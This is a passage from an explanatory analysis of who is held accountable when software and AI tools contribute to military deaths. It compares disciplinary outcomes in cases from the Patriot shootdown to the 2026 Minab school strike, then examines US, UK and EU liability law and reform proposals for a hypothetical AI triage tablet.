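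According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation found that the operators had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline.

The Patriot case is the best real precedent for the variant with no warning sign. A hidden fault produced a plausible but false answer, and people with very little time acted on it as they had been trained to. A medic in that position can reasonably expect similar treatment. The case also offers some support to a medic who has orders to rely on the tablet and no working radio. However, the Patriot crew believed they were about to die, so they had a reason to hurry that the medic may not have.

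If the crew were right to follow the rules, the next question is who should be held responsible for the rules. The British summary's recommendations cover equipment, airspace planning and liaison with the Americans, but not discipline. Raytheon built the Patriot and the US Army operated it, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) notes, and neither Britain nor the United States announced a penalty for anyone who had designed, bought or configured the system. Patriots later shot down an American F/A-18 in early April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

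John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote about both incidents for the American think tank CNAS, which describes their causes as a "complex mix of human and machine failures." *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the usual theories of military accidents pay too little attention to how armed forces buy and develop software. One of its examples is an earlier Patriot failure, in 1991, when a timing error in software that Raytheon had designed made the system less precise the longer it ran. Operators could not have spotted the error by watching the screen more closely. The system failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia.

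### Two destroyers and a touch screen

The US Navy reacted very differently to two collisions in the summer of 2017. On 17 June the destroyer USS Fitzgerald hit a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The officer in charge of the bridge, Lieutenant (junior grade) Sarah Coppock, had not called the captain, Commander Bryce Benson, who was asleep in his cabin. Benson's standing orders required her to call him when other ships came close.

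On 21 August USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The equipment played a larger part in this collision. The helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, so the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, ordered another sailor to take over the throttles. The crew moved the throttle controls to a second touch screen and unknowingly moved the steering too. The helmsman reported that the ship had lost steering, although the rudder could still be controlled from the second screen. The crew then slowed only one of the two propellers because they did not realise that the propeller controls were no longer linked, and the ship swung into the tanker's path.

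The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the McCain collision mainly on the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the design of the touch screens made mistakes more likely. Some of the sailors on the bridge were on loan from a ship with a different steering system.

In January 2018 the Navy announced that it would pursue charges of negligent homicide, dereliction and hazarding a vessel against both captains and three junior officers from the Fitzgerald. The homicide charges all failed or fell away. The cases ended as follows:

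- Coppock pleaded guilty to dereliction. She received a reprimand and lost half her pay for three months.
- Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction. He received a reprimand, lost $6,000 in pay and agreed to retire.
- Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training McCain's sailors to steer, pleaded guilty to dereliction and dropped one rank.
- Benson fought his case. His lawyers argued that senior admirals' public statements had made a fair trial impossible. The Navy dropped all charges in April 2019 and the Navy Secretary issued him a letter of censure. Lieutenant Natalie Combs, who had been in charge of the Fitzgerald's combat information centre, had the same result.

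Eight other crew members, four from each ship, faced non-judicial punishment. The Navy also removed both ships' captains from command, along with the admirals in charge of the Seventh Fleet and its carrier task force and the captain who led its destroyer squadron. It later removed the admiral in charge of surface forces.

Butler was court-martialed, but the sailors operating McCain's controls were not. His role resembled that of the medical officer who teaches medics to use the tablet. He had reportedly received very little instruction on the touch screens himself, which weakens the case that he was the source of the problem. His conviction still shows that a person can commit dereliction by training others poorly, even if they are not at the controls when someone dies.

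The Navy announced no penalty for Northrop Grumman, which had built the steering system, or for the officials who had bought and approved the screens. It did, sensibly, decide to put mechanical throttles back on its destroyers, which amounted to admitting that better training alone was not enough.

### The corpsman who never stood trial

Chief Hospital Corpsman Eric Gilmet's case comes closest to a prosecution for poor battlefield medicine, although the injury did not happen in battle. On New Year's Eve 2018, Gilmet and two Marine Raiders were at a bar in Erbil, Iraq, where a fight broke out with Rick Rodriguez, an American contractor and former Green Beret. Rodriguez fell and hit his head. The three men took him back to their base, where Gilmet stayed with him while he appeared to sleep. Rodriguez later stopped breathing, and died a few days afterwards in a hospital in Germany.

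Military prosecutors charged all three with involuntary manslaughter and negligent homicide. They alleged in part that Gilmet, given his medical training, should have recognised a serious head injury and got help. This resembles the medic's duty to reassess an expectant casualty, except that Gilmet had a single patient and several hours.

No court decided whether Gilmet's care of Rodriguez was adequate. In November 2021 a senior Marine lawyer, Colonel Christopher Shaw, told a group of military defence lawyers that their work for clients could affect their careers. Gilmet's military lawyers then felt unable to continue representing him. A judge found unlawful command influence (improper pressure on a case by people with military authority) and permanently dismissed the charges. An appeal court reversed the ruling, but the highest US military court restored the dismissal in August 2023, more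 than four and a half years after Rodriguez died.

A court-martial acquitted the two Marines of the charges over the death and convicted them of breaking an order against drinking. Gilmet's case shows that prosecutors are willing to charge a corpsman with homicide for failing a patient, and that such a charge can remain pending for years without ending in a conviction. Its dismissal does not establish anything about standards of care.

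### A trainee who needed watching

Seaman Kyle Mullen, 24, died of pneumonia in California in February 2022, a few hours after finishing Hell Week, the most gruelling part of Navy SEAL selection. He had struggled to breathe during the week and had needed oxygen. Medical staff examined him at the end and let him go to the barracks, where people without medical training kept watch over him while he got worse.

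A Navy investigation published in May 2023 found serious failings in how the course organised and supervised its medical care. Even if it had been reasonable to send Mullen to the barracks after the examination, he still needed somebody who could recognise that his condition had changed. The case is comparable to triage because an expectant casualty needs the same.

The Navy gave administrative letters to Captain Brian Drechsler, who ran the training centre, to Captain Bradley Geary, who ran the SEAL course, and to medical staff. Drechsler left his post early. The Navy then sought tougher discipline against Geary and the senior medical officer, Commander Erik Ramey, who contested it. The Navy eventually decided not to court-martial them. A board of inquiry, an administrative panel that decides whether an officer may stay in the service, reportedly cleared Geary.

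Scrutiny therefore reached well above the medical staff who had last seen Mullen, as it did after the ship collisions. But the penalties were much lighter, perhaps partly because Geary and Ramey could each point to other people's failures, and the investigation had found many.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The attack killed 42 people. The crew believed they were firing at a government building that the Taliban had captured.

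The aircraft had taken off in a hurry, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and the equipment that could have supplied the list in flight had failed. The aircraft then moved away from its planned position because of a missile threat. From there, the targeting system matched the coordinates to an empty field, so the crew looked for a building that fitted the description they had been given and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew stuck with the hospital.

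That sequence resembles the override variant. The crew had good reason to distrust the machine at first, but the machine later became correct. A medic who rejects a label because of a loose sensor could make the same mistake by continuing to ignore the tablet after somebody has reattached the sensor.

Military investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, and charged none of them with a crime. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, it suspended one officer from command and sent the officer home, reprimanded six people, formally counselled seven and sent two for retraining. It did not publish their names, so outsiders cannot match each penalty to a person's part in the attack.

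### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said 175 people were killed, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported in March that American investigators had concluded early on that the United States was probably responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound.

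The Pentagon has not released its findings, so most of what is known about AI's role comes from anonymous officials, who have not all agreed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed analysts for missing new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures.

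One analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the analyst recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. There may also have been a later chance to catch the mistake. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, published by CNN, reports that the databases displayed warnings when information was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings to produce targets quickly.

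By September, the reported findings gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence and deep cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. The headline suggests a much larger role for AI than those findings do. Staff had used Maven, Palantir's targeting system, to do in minutes what once took hours. Some reportedly expected it to flag stale information about the site, but it did not.

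These accounts are compatible. The false information came from people and old databases, and the mistake involving AI was assuming the software would catch it. Medics could make the same assumption about a tablet if nobody told them it does not check whether its sensors are attached.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. It still cannot correct the official databases. Pentagon officials stress that human commanders decide what to strike.

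Investigators may have little evidence of AI's role in other strikes. A US military spokesperson told Airwars that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in a particular airstrike (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). If a triage tablet's records were as poor, neither a prosecutor nor the medic's lawyer could show what it had displayed.

No discipline over Minab has been made public. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and an American official told CNN that the delay since then reflected failures going back years and many layers of possible mistakes. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised to publish an unclassified version, but it had not appeared by late September. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame by July, although the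 military had evidence of a strike on the school almost immediately. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using old intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a legal duty, so calling the strike a mistake does not settle whether anyone was at fault.

### Who paid, by rank

The table lists the penalties that became public. Cases marked "None announced" may still have led to penalties, because armed forces often keep minor ones private.

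| Case and deaths | People closest to the event | Their supervisors and immediate commanders | Senior commanders | Designers and purchasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 (2) | None | None | None | None announced |
| Fitzgerald, 2017 (7) | Officer in charge of the bridge convicted of dereliction, reprimanded and docked pay; a lieutenant censured after charges were dropped | Captain removed and censured after charges were dropped | Four removed after the two collisions | None announced |
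| McCain, 2017 (10) | No courts-martial for the sailors at the controls | Captain convicted of dereliction, removed, reprimanded, docked pay and retired; training chief convicted of dereliction and demoted | The same four | None announced |
| Gilmet, 2019 (1) | Corpsman's charges dismissed; two Marines acquitted over the death and convicted of drinking | None announced | None announced | Not relevant |
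| Mullen, 2022 (1) | Administrative letters for medical staff | Administrative letter for the course commander; no courts-martial | Administrative letter for the head of the training centre, who left early | Not relevant |
| Kunduz, 2015 (42) | Administrative penalties, without names | One officer suspended from command and sent home | A general among the 16 disciplined | None announced |
| Minab, 2026 (about 175) | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

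The Patriot operators received no penalty, and the McCain's captain and training chief fared worse than its helmsman. Blame therefore does not always move downward, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would suggest it should, since the operators and the helmsman were nearest the controls. The Fitzgerald was the one case in which the only person convicted was fairly junior. That person, Coppock, pleaded guilty, while her captain fought the case against him until it collapsed.

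The table doesn't show that all three people convicted of dereliction at courts-martial had pleaded guilty. Nobody who contested a charge over one of these deaths was convicted of it, whether captain, lieutenant, corpsman or Marine sergeant. Excessive comments by senior officers caused problems in two of the contested cases. Such problems are more likely when a death attracts more attention, so a medic whose case is in the news may have a better chance of escaping conviction than one whose case is unknown.

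The idea that commanders lose their careers after such deaths fits the Navy's ship cases very well but the other cases less well. A captain at sea has unusually complete authority over the ship, whereas an infantry commander who issues triage tablets shares responsibility with medical officers and procurement staff, and may find it easier to argue that someone else should have caught the fault.

Most of these deaths led to administrative penalties or no penalty, which is broadly what one would expect from the law on dereliction and homicide. Even the convictions carried light sentences. None of the three people convicted of dereliction went to prison, whereas Lawson, the lieutenant who left a Marine alone in the desert, received 49 days' confinement.

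### Why these cases prove so little

All seven cases became well known, six of them because many people died, an army or navy was embarrassed, or a bereaved family pressed the case hard. A corpsman who quietly loses a job after one patient's death would never appear in a set like this. If armies do push blame onto junior medics, they may do so mostly in such cases.

Changing one case in the comparison would also make the outcomes look considerably more lenient. Lawfare groups Kunduz and Minab with an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, in which American forces killed ten civilians they had misidentified, seven of them children. The Pentagon decided not to punish anyone. Replacing the Fitzgerald case with the Kabul strike would remove one of the three convictions.

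The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of rank on punishment. The victims in the ship collisions were American sailors whose families could press Congress for answers, while the victims in Kunduz and Minab were foreign civilians. The Navy handled some cases and a wartime command handled others. American authorities made all the disciplinary decisions, so these cases are no evidence of how Britain would treat a medic.

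The empty column for designers and purchasers is suggestive, but only two concluded cases, the Patriot and the McCain, depended on how a computer classified something or how its controls worked. Even if armed forces punished a designer or purchaser in half of all such cases, a sample of two would have a one in four chance of including no such punishment.

The table also shows who was punished but doesn't measure fault, so a captain who loses a command may have deserved a harsher penalty, and a chief who loses one rank may have deserved none. To find out whether medics bear more than their share of punishment, researchers would need a complete set of patient deaths that reached an official review, including those that drew little attention. Reviewers would also need to judge each person's fault before learning the penalty.

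## Why do developers, purchasers and states seldom answer, and what would change that?

Designers and purchasers rarely face penalties, partly because the law protects them. Courts-martial normally can't try civilians, and a soldier's family often can't bring a lawsuit, which is the usual way to make a company or a government explain a death. The rules that block these lawsuits mostly limit claims for money, so the armed forces can still discipline or prosecute the medic.

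### Why an American family usually can't sue the government

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members and their families cannot sue the government for injuries "incident to service". The case concerned Rudolph Feres, an Army lieutenant who died in a barracks fire that his widow blamed on a faulty heating system. The Court also decided two medical cases at the same time. In one, according to Air Force Times, surgeons at a military hospital had left a 30-by-18-inch towel in a soldier's abdomen.

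Congress had allowed people to sue the government for its employees' negligence, except for combatant activities in wartime. Judges created the much wider exception in *Feres*. By 1987 they had settled on three reasons: the relationship between the government and its troops is distinctively federal, troops and their families already receive disability and death benefits, and lawsuits would draw judges into sensitive military affairs. Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, called *Feres* "a difficult decision to justify" but voted to leave it alone, because Congress can change the rule and has repeatedly declined to. Scacchi and Levine (2026), in *Policymaking from the bench has harmed servicemembers for more than 75 years*, were still campaigning against it in August 2026.

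Congress created a limited alternative in 2019. Under the US Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Defense Department can compensate troops for malpractice in a military hospital or similar facility. The rules, in the eCFR's *Medical Malpractice Claims by Members of the Uniformed Services* (2021), exclude care in the field, at battalion aid stations and in any deployed setting. The comrade's family therefore has no claim under this process, however careless the medic was.

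Extending the process to the battlefield would not help much. The rules also exclude claims about the department's policy decisions on triage, claims arising from combatant activities in wartime, and product liability claims. The department pays only for the share of the harm that its own health care provider's malpractice caused. The family would have to prove that the medic or medical officer was negligent, and would recover nothing for the share caused by the sensor.

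Few claims succeed even in hospitals. *Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026), from the Department of War (the older name that the Defense Department now uses), reports that the department completed 80 claims in the year to September 2024 and offered to settle 12. It rejected 25 on the merits, 27 because the claimant had not corrected a deficient filing, such as one without an expert report, and 16 because they were late or otherwise ineligible. Claimants received offers in about a third of the cases decided on the quality of care. They can appeal within the department but not to a court.

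The medic doesn't pay damages either, because another section of the US Code makes a claim against the United States the only civil remedy for on-the-job negligence by military medical staff, including technicians. *Feres* blocks that claim when the patient is a soldier, so the family has nobody in the armed forces to sue. An American military medic is therefore not a liability sink in the financial sense.

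### When the family can sue the developer

*Feres* protects the government but not its contractors, so the family might be able to sue the tablet's developer under the law of an American state. The developer's best protection is the government contractor defence, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military's contract required it to open outward.

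The US Supreme Court held in *Boyle* that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

In the US Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six of the nine justices refused to give contractors broader protection in war zones. In 2016 a Taliban operative working under Fluor, a military contractor, carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The blast permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had stopped to question the bomber. The Army blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's poor supervision. The lower courts had dismissed Hencely's lawsuit because it arose from combatant activities, but Justice Thomas held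 that this was not enough, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained about.

Thomas repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. The same could apply to a triage tablet. If the contract required a ranking of casualties but didn't address lost signals, and the developer chose to display "expectant" when a sensor came loose, a lawsuit by the casualty's family could probably proceed. The developer would have a much stronger defence if the Army had approved that display in detail after hearing about the danger.

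As a useful side effect, the third condition rewards developers for disclosing faults. Once a developer has warned the approving official about loose sensors, the official can no longer claim not to have known about them. But the warning can also leave the family with nobody to sue, since it helps protect the developer under *Boyle* while *Feres* already protects the government.

A lawsuit against the developer could also bring attention back to the medic. The developer would have a strong incentive to argue that a careful medic would have noticed the fault or, in the ordered reliance variant, that the ban on overrides caused the death. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) explains that the three dissenting justices in *Hencely* similarly feared that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military,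 which would lead courts to examine combat decisions. Congress could still pass a law giving contractors more protection.

### Britain and the European Union

British families have better access to the courts. Milbourn explains that a 1947 law barred service personnel from suing the Crown over deaths and injuries caused by other members of the forces until its suspension in 1987. The main remaining barrier is combat immunity, which protects decisions in active operations. According to New Law Journal's *Armed forces* (2013), the Ministry of Defence has no duty to maintain a safe system of work in battle.

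*Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) narrowed this immunity. Some of the claims arose after one British Challenger tank fired on another in Iraq, and the claimants blamed inadequate training and a lack of equipment for recognising friendly vehicles. The UK Supreme Court held that combat immunity should not extend to planning and preparing for operations. Solicitors Journal's *Soldiers' Iraq damages claims can go ahead, Supreme Court rules* reports that Lord Hope, in the leading judgment, distinguished actual or imminent fighting from earlier decisions about training and equipment. The court let the negligence claims proceed without deciding whether anyone had been negligent, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013).

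If the comrade were British, his family would probably lose a claim about the medic's choice under fire. They would have a much better chance with a claim that officials, months earlier and far from the fighting, had issued tablets with a known sensor fault. A claim about the order against overrides falls somewhere between the two, and its chances might depend on whether the commander signed the order at a base in Britain or during the operation. Ellis, in *Access to justice for injured service personnel*, still sees significant legal and practical obstacles for injured troops.

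The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But it classifies software for triaging civilian emergency patients as high-risk, and gives its developers duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. A company that sold the same triage tablet to armed forces and ambulance services would have to meet those duties for the civilian version, and soldiers might benefit indirectly.

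The EU's new Product Liability Directive could cover a military tablet. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and has no general military exemption. If a German soldier died, for example, the family could claim against the developer without proving that anyone was careless. They would have to show that the tablet was defective and that the defect caused the death, although a court can presume either point if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The developer's liability to the family would not fall merely because a medic had also made a mistake.

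However, a developer can escape liability under the directive if scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. Software that an army writes for its own use would probably fall outside the directive, because nobody supplied it commercially. The directive also does not bind Britain or the United States.

### What a state owes another state

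International law can hold a state responsible for a death even if no guilty person is identified. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their instructions, and the Hague Convention of 1907 requires it to pay compensation, where appropriate, for violations of the laws of war. If a triage tablet systematically puts wounded prisoners last, the prisoners' own state can seek redress without proving who chose the setting or what that person intended.

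This has worked, up to a point, for medical care. After the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission in The Hague found both states liable for giving prisoners of war inadequate medical care, without convicting any doctor or camp commander. It later awarded damages to each side.

Such commissions are rare because both states usually have to agree to one. The claim also belongs mainly to the prisoner's state rather than his family. The comrade died in the care of his own army, so no other state would have a reason to claim for him. His family would have to rely on national law or, in Europe, on the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Smith*, the UK Supreme Court let the right-to-life claims go forward but thought it far from clear that they would succeed.

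### Do these rules direct blame towards the medic?

The table shows who could face consequences for the comrade's death under American law.

| Who | Can the family sue? | What else can happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Medic | No | Loss of permission to practise, discipline or court-martial |
| Medical officer or unit commander | No | The same, plus removal from command for a commander |
| Approving official, if a civilian | No | Discipline as a government employee, but normally no court-martial |
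| The government | No | Inquiries by Congress or inspectors |
| Developer | Possibly | Loss of contracts |

A family that wants someone to answer for the death therefore has more reason to press for action against the medic. A court-martial can hear evidence in public, but the malpractice claims process, where it applies, gives the family no way to make the department hand over evidence. The department can also decide a claim using confidential quality reviews without showing them to the family.

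*Beck* shows how an individual can be held criminally responsible while the state avoids civil liability. In 2021 a civilian government employee, distracted by her phone, turned a government van into the path of Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck's motorcycle at an Air Force base in Missouri. Beck, who was going home for lunch, died. The driver pleaded guilty to criminal negligence, but the courts dismissed a lawsuit by Beck's widow against the government.

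But the driver accepted full fault for the accident, so *Beck* does not show that *Feres* causes the wrong person to be blamed. Prosecutors also decide whom to charge, regardless of what a family wants, and the Patriot operators were not punished although the same immunities applied. The rules limit the alternatives to blaming the medic, but they don't require anyone to blame the medic.

Allowing more lawsuits without changing the current malpractice rules might make matters worse. Under those rules, compensation depends on proving that a health care provider fell below the standard of care. If Congress extended them to the battlefield, the family's lawyer would have to prove that the medic fell below that standard and could not base the claim on the faulty tablet. A finding of malpractice would then go to the Defense Health Agency for use in quality reviews.

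The HERO Act, a current bill, would avoid that problem but would not help the family either. *Hudson, Issa Reintroduce HERO Act to Protect Service Members Harmed by Medical* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Richard Hudson, describes a plan to replace the malpractice process with lawsuits in federal court and allow up to ten years to bring a claim. According to Congress.wiki's *HERO Act*, the bill would still exclude battalion aid stations and facilities in combat zones.

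### Sharing the cost

Reforms matter most where the medic is least to blame, either because there was no warning sign or because orders forbade an override. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith (2024) propose risk pooling for medical AI in England and Wales, with developers and clinical users sharing the financial risk because both contribute to the outcome. Parliament would have to legislate, since judges could not create such a scheme by themselves. Fotheringham and Smith cite two British laws as models. One makes employers jointly liable for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and the other makes insurers pay first after accidents involving automated cars.

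The developer and the armed forces could pay into a pool for each triage tool to compensate the families of soldiers who die. If there was no warning sign, the family would receive money without having to prove that the medic was careless. The developer would also have a reason to prevent further deaths. Suppose that a better sensor clip would cost $300,000 and prevent two deaths, and that each death cost the developer $375,000. Fitting the clip would save the developer $450,000 overall, but if it paid nothing for deaths, it would save money by leaving the clip out.

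In the ordered reliance variant, the pool would pay the family but leave the ban in place, unless the unit's budget also shrank. The main objection is that sharing responsibility may dilute it, as it seemed to do in Liu and Wu's experiment. A defence contractor could also add its contributions to the price of the tablet, so that taxpayers would fund both halves of the pool. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors were already expected to reconsider their pricing after *Hencely*.

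*Common enterprise liability* would treat everyone who worked together to produce and use the tablet as one group, and let the family recover damages from any of them. The law professor David Vladeck proposed this for the makers of self-driving cars in 2014. It suits a death caused by several small lapses, because the family wouldn't have to separate the developer's mistake from the approving official's. But careful participants may have to pay for harm that careless ones caused. If *Feres* still protected the government, the developer could have to pay all the damages, even when the real cause was a commander's ban on overrides.

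The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for harm in war without anyone having to prove an individual's guilt. Her 2016 proposal covered serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, and she later extended it to civilians harmed by lawful attacks. As proposed, it would not cover the comrade, a soldier killed by a wound and a lack of care. A version for triage could make the army pay whenever its software led to a treatable casualty being left untreated, which would cover both variants. States would probably resist it, since they would have to agree to pay for mistakes that now cost them nothing. They might also come to treat the payments as a routine cost of war.

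Compensation without an inquiry can leave a family dissatisfied. The Justice Gap's *Plans to remove duty of care for British soldiers branded as shameful* reports that when the Ministry of Defence proposed wider combat immunity as part of its "Better combat compensation" plans, lawyers objected that this would shield the ministry from scrutiny by the courts. Any compensation pool for triage deaths should therefore include an investigation whose findings the family can read.

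### An official who signs before medics use the tool

An armed force could require one named official to accept responsibility for a triage tool before any unit receives it. The official would sign a statement covering the tool's error rate, the patients it was tested on, what happens when a sensor fails, and what medics should do without a radio. This responsibility is narrower than Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" because the official would answer for the decision to field the tool, not for every later mistake.

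If there was no warning sign, the family would know whom to ask why the army had used the tablet. The official would deserve punishment only for ignoring evidence or failing to seek it. The signed statement would also partly solve the problem in *Billig*, where nobody could agree on the surgeon's duties. In the ordered reliance variant, the official could require an exception for a silent radio as a condition of use, so a commander who removed the exception would be departing from a written rule.

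The army risks moving the crumple zone up a few ranks. A colonel who signs 40 such statements a year, under pressure to issue equipment quickly, may have little more control than the medic. Officers also change posts every few years, and the person who signed may have retired before anyone dies. For the signature to be more than a formality, the official needs the authority to refuse, enough time and expert help to read the test results, and a duty to review the decision when reports of errors arrive.

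### Protecting people who report errors

A protected reporting system would let medics report faults and near misses without fear that the armed forces would use the reports to punish them. It would come too late for the first casualty in the no-warning variant, but a medic who had noticed a loose sensor the week before might have reported it. Under ordered reliance, medics could report that the radio kept failing and that the ban was unworkable. A reporting system may be the cheapest of the proposals, and it doesn't require Congress to change *Feres*.

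Protecting safety reports can also hide misconduct and keep facts from families. American forces already deal with this in aviation by running a confidential safety investigation alongside a separate one for legal purposes. If triage cases were divided the same way, investigators would keep confidential what a medic volunteered in a safety report. Prosecutors could still use the tablet's log and witness testimony, so a medic who deliberately left someone to die could not avoid trial by reporting it first.

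Reporting systems have to function where medics work. GAO's *Military Health Care* (2026) reports that in 2023 the Defense Department told the Army, Navy and Air Force to update their policies on clinical quality in operational settings, such as field hospitals. The services had not issued the updated policies by December 2024.

### Shielding medics who act in good faith

A more direct reform would protect a medic from punishment for following or overriding the tablet in good faith. If there was no warning sign, the medic has probably committed no offence, so the protection would change the outcome little, but it could spare the medic a long investigation. It would make more difference when the medic has been ordered to rely on the tablet and may face a charge for either following or overriding it. With this protection, the medic could treat the comrade when the radio was down and answer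 only for whether the decision was honest.

That test is also the proposal's weakness, because a medic can honestly believe an expectant label without looking at the casualty. If good faith alone were enough, the shield would protect a medic who ignored a man who was talking, and a dying prisoner could lose the care that the Geneva Conventions guarantee. Commanders would also find it harder to enforce sensible triage rules. A national law could not excuse wilful killing in any case, since states have to prosecute grave breaches.

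A narrower legal protection would work better. It could apply only if the medic examined the casualty as far as time and danger allowed, had a medical reason for the choice, and kept reassessing anyone left untreated. For most charges, this would nearly restate the existing test of reasonable care. It would help mainly with the offence of disobeying orders, where a reasonable medical decision does not necessarily excuse disobedience. With a clear exception to that offence, medics would also know before a patrol that they may use their own judgement.

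### What defence policy has adopted

None of the main published American or British defence AI policies creates a risk pool, common enterprise liability, war torts or a legal shield for medics. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles make personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, but do not assign responsibility for a particular tool to a specific person. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before the military fields them, but does not cover triage software. The department's January 2026 AI strategy concentrates on adopting the technology faster.

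Britain has come closer to the idea of a named official. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, requires major defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer has to make sure that AI projects follow the rules, which could help expose a sensor fault before medics receive the tablets. The role is less likely to catch an order like the one against overrides, because a company commander can quickly write one long after the senior officer has approved the tool.
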